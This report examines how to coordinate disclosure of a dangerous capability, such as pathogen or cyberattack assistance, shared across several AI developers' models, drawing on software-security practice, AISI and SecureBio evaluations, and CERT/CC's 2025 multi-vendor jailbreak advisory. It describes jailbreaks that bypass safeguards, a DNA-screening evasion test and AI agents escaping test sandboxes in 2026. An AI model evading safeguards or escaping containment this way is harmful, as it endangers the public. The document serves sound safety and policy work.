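# Coordinating disclosure of a dangerous capability found in several developers' AI models

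## Multi-vendor disclosure in software security, and what changes for AI capabilities

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling a product's makers about a dangerous fault, giving them time to act, and then telling the public. Software security has worked this way for about three decades, and its hardest cases are those in which one fault affects many companies' products. People who test AI models now face a similar situation. They may find that several competing developers' models can all do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as guiding a user through making a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. They then have to work out which developers and governments to tell, and how much to tell each of them.

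An early case of this kind involved machine learning models that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a neural network, which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can make it give wrong answers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, published a note about the problem. CERT/CC called it "a vulnerability in the algorithm", which meant that every company using the method had it. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* considers whom a coordinator might contact. The inventors of gradient descent might be interested, but they do not run the deployed systems, and another paper from them would not fix the flaw. The companies that build such models into products could act, but nobody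 has a list of them, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a product contains such a model.

Researchers who find flaws in AI systems also have to work out where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers came to the team several times with flaws that implicated more than one developer, asking where to send the report. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. The team compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw, so a researcher who reports to only one developer has probably not reached the others.

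### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC's staff describe coordinated disclosure as a loop. Someone finds a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit, and repeatedly asks what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) contains the usual names for the people in that loop. FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams), an international association of organisations' security incident response teams, wrote the guidelines with a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

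The finder is the person or organisation that identifies the problem. The vendor makes or maintains the product. A defender is anyone responsible for protecting systems from attacks, such as a system administrator or a company that sells protective tools. A coordinator is a third party that helps finders and vendors handle and publish the information. FIRST defines this role as optional.

In the simplest case, no coordinator takes part. The finder writes to the vendor's security address with enough documentation to verify the problem. The vendor confirms receipt, checks the claim and agrees on a publication date with the finder while its engineers write a fix. Defenders may build detection rules, as long as attackers can't infer the weakness from them. On the agreed date, the vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability and what users should install.

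The private period before that date is the embargo. During it, users run a product that several people know to be unsafe, and they cannot protect themselves. The justification is that attackers usually do not know about the flaw, and publishing without a fix would inform them and give users nothing to install. This reasoning fails once attackers know, so FIRST recommends an embargo only when there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public or under attack. FIRST sets no length for the embargo. According to the security company PortSwigger, many researchers keep to 90 days, as Google's Project Zero does. In an internet survey of about 400 researchers that FIRST cites, 4% rejected embargoes and published everything immediately, while 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure.

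### One flaw in many vendors' products

When one finder reports a flaw to one vendor, there is one conversation and one disclosure date to agree on. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) distinguishes two ways a flaw can end up in many products. One is a vertical supply chain, in which the products share a component. One vendor writes the fix, and every company that builds on the component has to integrate, test and ship it. A fix to an Android code library might pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone maker, then to the network carrier, and each handover lowers the chance that it reaches the phone in good time or at all.

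In a horizontal supply chain, each vendor has made the same mistake in its own code, sometimes because all of them followed the same faulty specification or copied the same sample program. They have no common component to repair, so each must write its own fix. CERT/CC still counts the 2002 vulnerabilities in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has coordinated. In another case, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps that left encrypted connections open to interception, and dealt with thousands of vendors.

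A dangerous capability in several developers' models looks like the horizontal kind, because each developer trained its own model and no upstream supplier can repair them all. Other companies usually build products on each developer's models, which adds a vertical chain below each one. Lauren McIlvenny is technical director of threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says of AI flaws generally that someone who spots a problem in one system is not looking for the same weakness across all the vendors and integrators.

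CERT/CC's coordinators admit that they find it hard to be fair in multi-vendor cases. They are "almost guaranteed" to overlook some downstream vendor, or to have some vendors ready to release while others are not. An overlooked vendor learns of the flaw on publication day, at the same time as attackers. A vendor that finishes early can hold its fix back, which leaves its own customers exposed, or release it, which may reveal to attackers that rival products have the same flaw. If every vendor waits for the others, the slowest one sets the release date. CERT/CC has written a formal protocol, Vultron, for tracking where each party stands, but its staff find that the hard part is nearly always the people, who differ in their motives and in how much time and energy they have.

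Failing to coordinate can also leave software vulnerable for years. FIRST gives the example of "httpoxy", a vulnerability in a common way of connecting web servers to programs. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how it affected the other implementations until 2016, when an exploit turned up in real use. The investigation led to 14 entries in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The second example is more troubling because it shows that vendors can leave a publicly known problem unfixed until someone demonstrates an exploit. One implementation of DNS, the internet's naming system, had protection against a certain attack in 1999, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists. Many other implementations lacked that protection until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical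 exploit.

### The FIRST guidelines

The international standards on vulnerability disclosure are written mainly for vendors and focus on one finder reporting to one company. FIRST wrote its guidelines for cases with more parties. The first version introduced the roles and worked through examples. Version 1.1, published in 2020, added the lessons learned since then, according to Serge Droz, then FIRST's chair, who spoke to PortSwigger. FIRST groups its advice under six practices.

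Laying the groundwork means that, before anything goes wrong, each party publishes its disclosure policy, including timelines, and gets to know its peers. Clear and consistent communication means negotiating dates openly, acknowledging every message, and never depending on a single contact. To build trust, parties encrypt sensitive messages, test fixes thoroughly, and avoid legal threats, which discourage researchers from reporting. They minimise exposure through the embargo itself, fixes released on a predictable schedule without new features, and workarounds, even ones that make the product somewhat worse. If the secret leaks early, the vendor responds quickly by setting a priority timeline and issuing an interim advisory. The last practice is to use coordinators when appropriate, especially when there are many vendors, one of them does not answer, or the parties disagree. If there are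 several coordinators, they should choose one to lead.

Most of this also applies to AI developers. They too can publish contact addresses and agree on a lead coordinator, whatever the report is about. The advice on exposure applies less well because most of it concerns how to deliver a fix. The most useful part of it for AI developers is the workaround that degrades the product, which might mean refusing a whole category of questions or limiting who may use the model.

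FIRST then sorts cases into five "use cases", numbered from 0 and ordered roughly from simple to complex. Use case 0, in which no vulnerability exists, is included only for completeness. In use case 1, a vulnerability exists but no users are affected, for instance because the product is still under development. The vendor fixes it quietly and normally doesn't need to coordinate. FIRST makes exceptions, including when a similar product could have the same weakness or when the weakness belongs to a previously unknown class. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is in use case 1. It has no users to warn, but the exceptions apply if competitors are training similar models.

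FIRST's use case 2 is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it lists eight variants in which the process goes wrong. These include a finder, vendor or coordinator publishing the details too soon, a vendor never fixing the problem, peer vendors not communicating with one another, and a finder reporting a shared flaw to only one vendor. One cause FIRST lists for early publication by finders is that there are too many vendors for the finder to handle.

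In use case 3, the finder or a vendor announces that a vulnerability exists before the fix is out. The announcement names the product, the worst that could happen and the date of the full advisory, but doesn't hint at how the attack works. FIRST describes this as common when many vendors are involved and confidentiality is hard to keep. On 28 April 2016, the OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, announced that it would release fixes for several serious defects on 3 May, giving users and downstream vendors five days to prepare. In use case 4, someone publishes or exploits the vulnerability before the vendor knows about it. In January 2015, for example, researchers presented a paper on how to attack programs that used a component from the Apache Commons project. In November, a blog post followed with working exploits for several products, whose makers had received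 no direct warning.

### Why CERT/CC exists, and what it cannot do

CERT/CC grew out of an emergency in which nobody was responsible for coordinating the response. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread through many defence and research computers. According to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991), an informal network of internet users and administrators managed and resolved the incident. Scherlis and Squires, who had been close to the response, then sent the head of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) a confidential memo recommending a team on duty around the clock. Communications of the ACM quotes Scherlis describing the worm as the point "when scale overtook trust" and dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team to 14 November.

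When DARPA (1988) announced the team that December, it argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to cover so many kinds of computers and networks, each with its own weaknesses. Solutions therefore had to come from an organised community of experts, which the new centre would support and coordinate. The centre would also build a network of contacts, including technical experts, site managers, industry, government officials and investigators, so that it would already know whom to call in the next emergency.

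DARPA's announcement gave the centre this coordinating role but no power to order vendors to act. A vendor may decide that a repair costs too much, or that the report does not describe a vulnerability. FIRST advises that vendors can choose not to deal with coordinators that have a history of uncoordinated disclosure. CERT/CC puts pressure on vendors mainly through publication. A coordinator can set a deadline and tell the public once it passes. CERT/CC has also told users what to do when a product was unsafe, and in 2004 it caused controversy by advising people to use a browser other than the most popular one.

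That pressure works because publication helps attackers but also lets users protect themselves by switching products or turning off a feature. The people put at risk by a dangerous AI capability are mostly not the model's users. Revealing which model can help make a pathogen does not protect the people it might harm, but it does show someone who wants to make one which model to try. If a coordinator carried out a threat to publish, the harm would therefore fall mainly on the public.

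CERT/CC has nonetheless begun to accept reports about AI. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one submission into a standard report and sends it to the developers, databases and coordinators the reporter selects, which can include CERT/CC's reporting platform. CERT/CC and the Software Engineering Institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review the reports that arrive there and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. McIlvenny says they can then issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes to alert everyone with an affected product. CVE numbers and vulnerability notes were both designed for flaws that an identifiable vendor can fix.

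### Vulnerability, safeguard failure and capability

Reports about AI models mix together three things that call for different responses.

A software vulnerability in an AI product is much like one in any other software. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites CVE-2023-29374, an entry in the CVE catalogue, which let an attacker exploit a language model to run code on somebody else's computer. The fault lay in the software around the model. Programmers can change the faulty code, publish a new version and ask people to install it. Once they do, the attack no longer works, and anyone can check that.

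A safeguard failure lets users get around the measures that block access to something the model can do. The typical example is a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers a question it was trained to refuse. Longpre and colleagues single out "universal" flaws, which can affect many developers' systems at once. The developer can block a particular wording, and if the model runs on its own servers, users don't have to install anything. But the model learned to refuse from examples, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and another wording may get past the refusal. Filters that screen requests are often classifiers of the kind covered by CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, in which CERT/CC concluded that such models, in current practice, "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with them. Cattell and colleagues add two difficulties for outsiders.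 A model has no sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and a company may change its online service without visible version numbers, so that a finder cannot reproduce the old behaviour. Software catalogues have handled such cases inconsistently. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, but the finding received no CVE number.

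A capability is what a model can do when nothing stops it. Suppose testers find that four developers' models, with the safeguards removed by their developers, can each guide a person with little training through growing a dangerous pathogen. The CVE programme counts something as a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, but here every component works. Cattell and colleagues propose a broader term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope, but this capability may be within the intended scope of a model built to be good at biology. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions that allow the violation of a safety or security policy, and the capability may allow none while the safeguards hold. Of their terms, "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident,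 fits best.

Cattell and colleagues write that fixing a problem in a model may require steps such as retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Any of these can remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind, because growing a pathogen and studying it draw on overlapping knowledge of biology. In practice, a developer will often keep the capability and strengthen the safeguards around it, so the weaknesses of safeguards remain a problem. A developer that has released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies. FIRST defines exposure as the time from a vulnerability's discovery until nobody can exploit it any longer, which for a capability may never end.

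A single message from a tester can contain all three, and the recipient may address only the easiest. If a jailbreak revealed that a model can help with a pathogen, the developer may block the jailbreak and consider the matter closed, although the model still has the capability.

### Four assumptions behind the software model

Multi-vendor disclosure depends on four assumptions. They hold imperfectly but well enough in software security, and each is in doubt for a dangerous AI capability.

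Multi-vendor disclosure assumes that someone can list the affected products. CERT/CC expects to miss a few vendors, but an inventory of components will often show whether a product includes the faulty library. An AI model's capability can stay hidden until a tester tries hard enough to draw it out, so a coordinator may be unable to tell whether another developer's model has it too.

It also assumes that a fix exists, or that vendors could write one in a reasonable time. FIRST describes the embargo as time to investigate and develop fixes. If a vendor will not repair its product, FIRST says it should explain why and could point users to an alternative. When the problem is an AI capability, the embargo has no obvious end date, and the alternative product may have the same capability.

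Multi-vendor disclosure also assumes that a vendor told about a vulnerability can do little with the information except fix its own product. FIRST's concern about competition is that a vendor might withhold information from its peers for a perceived advantage, and the remedy is to share more. No vendor wants to add a rival's security hole to its own software, but an AI developer might well want a rival's capability, since skill in biology or in finding software flaws can also be sold. The developer could learn what to train for from a notice that others have the capability.

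Finally, the practice depends on a neutral coordinator. CERT/CC does not compete with the vendors it contacts, and it had worked with them for decades before it began corresponding with AI developers. No organization has a comparable record with dangerous capabilities. A coordinator would have to hold hazardous evidence, keep the trust of rival companies, and deal with governments that may want the capability for themselves.

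## Showing that several developers' models share the capability

A finder who suspects that competing developers' models share a dangerous capability has to test each model, because there is no inventory of components to check. The tests have to be good enough that a reluctant developer cannot easily dismiss the results. The aim is a class-wide finding, meaning evidence that several developers' models have the capability.

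There is no standard method for showing that several developers' models share a capability. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that people who probe AI systems for flaws have not agreed on the scope of the exercise or on how to judge its results. But two organisations that test many developers' models have published enough about their work to show what a sound procedure looks like. They are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

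### Stating the task and the threshold

Before seeing any results, the finder writes down what a model must do and what will count as success, because afterwards it is easy to pick a threshold that gives the expected list of models.

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) gives results for several models, including two from Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but it completed 16 steps on average. Both models have the capability if the threshold is half the steps, but only Mythos Preview has it if the threshold is a full takeover.

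The task description also has to include the test's limits. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and lacks security tools that real networks often have, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access. A finder who told developers that their models "can attack corporate networks" would claim more than this test supports.

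### Giving every model the same test

Each model should get the same questions, tools, budget and number of runs. SecureBio, for example, runs nine companies' models with identical configurations for a public dashboard. The easiest tests to repeat this way are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a program can grade. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that benchmarks are the only evaluations whose results people can easily compare across developers.

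Identical settings may suit some models better than others, though. What a model achieves depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities through prompting, tools or further training. Elicitation includes setting the token budget, the amount of text an AI agent may read and write before the testers stop it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the budget affects results. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. For the simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and it expects that models would do better with more.

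A finder therefore needs two rounds of testing. The first uses the same settings for every model so the results are comparable. In the second, the finder tries to get the best performance from each model, which is closer to what a determined user would do. The finder should record the budget, number of runs, tools, exact model version and dates. SecureBio publishes these details for its own assessments and says when it thinks its access was insufficient. For its work on GPT-5.5, it had two pre-release versions for one week in April 2026, and three specialists spent about 22 hours questioning them, in addition to the automated tests.

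The finder also has to rule out that the models have seen the answers. If a test leaked onto the web, several developers may have trained on it by accident, and their models could then score well without having the capability. SecureBio keeps some questions private and checks whether models do worse on those. Cyber tests also have to run on well-isolated machines, because AI agents broke out of such tests in 2026 and attacked real organisations.

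### Separating ability from safeguards

A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that request, not that the model lacks the capability. Some studies nevertheless combine refusal and inability in one score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave a long-form virology test ten times to each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scored every refusal as 0. This is a reasonable way to measure how much help an ordinary user would get, but a poor way to find out which models have a capability, because a model that refuses every question gets the same score as one that can't answer any.

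One of those four models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and SecureBio's results show how misleading a zero could be. On a test about working with especially dangerous human pathogens, Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, but on the few it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which refused almost none. Scores that leave out refusals, which SecureBio calls "refusal-corrected", are better than zeros but still uncertain, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the rest. Comparing models only on questions that all of them answered would reduce this problem.

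It is better to test a version of the model without safeguards. SecureBio did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and one task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for launch refused outright, as did other leading models with their safeguards on. The version without safeguards scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, although the method it found would be inconvenient to carry out. This result shows that one developer's model has the capability, but the other developers' models might have matched it if they had also been tested without safeguards.

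Refusals can also be partial. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused all or part of 23% of attempts at the same DNA screening task, but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. A program that searches transcripts for refusal phrases would count these attempts as safe. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 frequently refuses when a prompt's stated purpose does not match the test environment, so it may refuse an obviously artificial test more often than a rival's model would.

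Only the developer can supply a version of a closed model without safeguards, so it is hard for a finder to finish testing before telling anyone. Asking five companies for unrestricted models to test one kind of pathogen work would reveal a good deal about the suspected capability. SecureBio asks for such versions in every assessment, so its requests reveal little. An academic who discovers a capability by chance does not make such requests routinely, and may be able to confirm the finding only in open-weight models, whose refusals anyone can remove with further training.

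### What ten failures can rule out

The finder can then give every model version one of three entries. "Shown" means the version met the threshold. "Not shown after stated effort" means it didn't, and the entry must include the number of runs and the budget. "Untested" covers models nobody has run and models that refused so often that the test measured only their safeguards. There is no entry for "absent", because testing can't establish that a model lacks the capability.

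Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. The conventional 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four.

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
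|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would fail all ten test runs only about 3% of the time, so ten runs are enough to detect it. But a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and a user who could retry the attack 20 times with that model would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. How much it matters to miss such a model depends on how much an attacker loses by failing. These figures apply only to the set-up that the finder used, and don't show how the model would do with a larger budget or better tools.

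Before sending a notice, the finder should ask a second team to repeat the test, preferably with its own prompts and software. Otherwise, a scoring mistake would mislead every recipient. The finder can then put the list of entries, with both teams' results side by side, into one of the report forms that researchers have proposed for AI flaws.

### A network attack that two developers' models could complete

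AISI's results on "The Last Ones" show how quickly such a list can change. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A finding about one developer's models had become class-wide within weeks. A finder working from AISI's published results would have recorded the following.

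| Model | Developer | Full takeovers | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | Shown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | Shown |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3 of 10 | Shown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 10 | Not shown after 10 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0 of 10 | Not shown after 10 runs |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 0 of 5 | Not shown after 5 runs |
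| Models from Google, Meta and xAI | | No runs listed in April | Untested |

All the runs with zero takeovers used the full budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex had only five such runs, so its entry is much weaker evidence than the two above it.

Ten runs are too few to rank the models that succeeded. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance in about a quarter of comparisons. The ranking hardly matters for a notice, because three complete takeovers are enough to show that a model can carry one out.

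Part of the capability's apparent spread between developers came from delays in testing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but SecureBio had been testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 since 2 April. OpenAI may therefore have had a model with this capability when AISI named Mythos Preview as the only model that had completed the attack. Notifying only Anthropic in April would have left out a developer that probably needed the notice just as much.

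AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI warned against reading too much into this because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections before reaching the industrial part. A month later, a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, without any new release. Entries of "not shown" therefore need a date, and the finder should repeat the test when a developer updates the model.

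No other team appears to have published a replication on AISI's networks. The nearest comparison comes from the security company Irregular, which uses its own network-attack simulations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This is further evidence that OpenAI's models can carry out such attacks, but it comes from a different test and covers only one developer.

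### The Virology Capabilities Test

An example from biology is more complete, because the testers found a capability in several developers' models, told those developers privately, and published months later. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help with laboratory work that goes wrong. A typical question describes a virus growing in a certain type of cell and a problem with the experiment, then asks for the most likely cause. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built the test. They recruited virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience, and 68 of them wrote over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team removed questions that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount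 of material they judged too hazardous, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The format used for the comparison is hard even for experts, because a model or person has to pick out every correct statement from a list, and the correct answer is the consensus of several virologists, with whom any one expert may disagree. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. With the experts' average as the threshold, models from at least three developers had the capability.

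*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* partly confirms this. It tests models released up to April 2025, ten times each, on the 101 VCT questions that have no image. o3 did about twice as well as the expert virologists on these questions too.

The threshold also limits what the finding means. SecureBio stresses that the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers only standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. A notice based on the VCT could accurately say that several developers' models give better troubleshooting advice than the average specialist, but not that they enable a novice to make a virus.

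The authors did send such a notice. Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a Time article from April 2025, reports that they had sent their results to the major AI developers months earlier. He describes four reactions:

- xAI published a draft risk management framework that cited the test.
- OpenAI told Time that it had put new safeguards against biological misuse on o3 and o4-mini, its newest models. In a thousand-hour testing campaign, it said, these had flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology.
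- Anthropic included its models' VCT results in its recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model, but proposed no specific measures.
- Google declined to comment.

xAI's draft is the easiest to connect to the notice. xAI (2025) dated it 20 February, about two months before the Time article, and it already contained the experts' 22.1% and a best model score of 35.4% from January. As an example of a threshold, xAI suggested that Grok should score no more than 15%. This was a demanding figure, but Grok could meet it by refusing, and the draft applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. It listed safeguards that xAI "may potentially utilize" and promised a new version within three months. A later version carries the date 20 August 2025, six months after the draft. OpenAI's safeguards were more concrete, but OpenAI may have planned them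 anyway.

The notice reached the developers privately and well before publication, as good practice in software security requires, but they did not all respond in the same way. Nothing in Chow's account suggests that the researchers asked for a particular response or set a deadline. The notice also came late. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert, so the public had been using models above the threshold for more than a year when the results came out. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary of the findings, cites this as a reason for more rigorous testing before models launch.

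Scores have continued to rise since then. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks the test, lists 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that major developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose members in 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Released | VCT score | Source |
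|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | tested April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen this only once before, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

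Open-weight models have also reached the experts' level. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the open-weight Code World Model scored roughly the same as the human experts on the 101 questions without images. The other open models in the comparison did as well or better, and the pattern was similar on SecureBio's related test about human pathogens. A finder can therefore no longer assume that only a few companies control this kind of virology advice.

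### Listing the developers who will have the capability soon

A list of current models goes out of date quickly, so the finder should also estimate which developers will have the capability next. For companies with closed models, AISI's cyber work is a rough guide. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer whose best model can handle tasks half as long as the leading model's would be about five months behind. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the faster trend, so the finder should treat five months as an upper limit.

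In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index, which combines many tests. The gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay is longer for cyber capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index. The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's general index, the delay there is nearly eight months instead of four.

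A finder could have used these figures to estimate when an open-weight model would reach the same level as Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". A delay of four months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 gives early August, Epoch's cyber figure gives early October to early November, and a delay of eight months gives early December. These dates are rough because an average over many tests may not hold for one particular attack, and the leading developer may have had the capability for some time before announcing it.

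The finder should keep these forecasts separate from the three entries, because a developer that reads "expected by October" as "shown" could fairly object that nobody has tested its model. The dates still help with planning, since the finder has to reach the developers of open-weight models before release, and so before the earliest date in the range.

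## Choosing who brings the developers together

A finder with a dated list of models still has to get the finding to their developers, and no organisation is the obvious choice to pass it on. CERT/CC accepts reports about AI, although nearly all its experience is with software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement for sharing news of dangerous capabilities, but it covers only the Forum's six members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a new standards body, and researchers have proposed a coordination centre for AI flaws. The finder, sometimes itself a developer, could also write to every developer directly.

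### Five tests for a convener

Whoever brings the parties together is the convener. Five things matter in choosing one: reach, independence, verification, secrecy and leverage.

Reach is the share of developers on the finder's list that will read and answer the convener's message. The list includes developers likely to have the capability soon, and in late 2026 several of those are Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

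A convener is independent if it has nothing to gain or lose from a particular developer being notified. A convener with a commercial stake might leave out a competitor or withhold a finding that would embarrass a company that funds it.

Someone has to verify the finding before passing it on, because every recipient will ask whether it is true. Verifying a dangerous capability takes specialists in the subject and usually versions of the models without safeguards. Secrecy depends on how many people handle the evidence and what obliges them to keep quiet.

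CERT/CC usually gets recipients of its reports to act by threatening to publish, but that threat works badly for a dangerous capability. A convener of AI developers needs another way to make them act, such as a contract or a membership they would not want to lose.

It is hard to do well on all five. Each extra recipient improves reach but also makes a leak more likely. A convener also needs the developers' help to test models without safeguards, which gives it a reason not to upset them.

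### CERT/CC and its 2025 advisory

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already coordinated one AI finding across most of the large developers. Its advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers two ways of getting AI services to ignore their safeguards, one reported by David Kuzsmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. Each worked on many companies' services with almost the same wording. The advisory lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service as affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, and all of these except Meta AI as affected by Liddle's.

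CERT/CC wrote to seven companies and published on 25 April 2025.

| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Statement in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Considers it a traditional jailbreak |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, which offers xAI's Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft has no entry, although the advisory names its Copilot as affected. CERT/CC may have overlooked Microsoft, as its coordinators say they can hardly avoid missing a vendor, or Microsoft may have dealt with the report in some other way.

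DeepSeek replied on 27 March. The reporter seems to have believed that the model had revealed its internal parameters and instructions, and DeepSeek answered that the model had made these up. It called the problem a jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections. On that basis CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, even though its advisory also lists DeepSeek among the affected services. Every other company's status is "Unknown". According to the advisory, various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement. Other companies may have replied privately, but the public cannot tell which of them changed anything.

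A developer told about a dangerous capability could give a similar answer with more justification, because it could truthfully say that nothing in its product is broken. CERT/CC's categories of "affected" and "not affected" would give the coordinator little basis for disputing that answer.

CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own" but thought that their presence in so many services increased the risk. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a dangerous capability. If five developers' models can help with a pathogen and only one developer blocks such requests, a determined user can go to the other four. Rating the severity of each model separately would not account for that risk.

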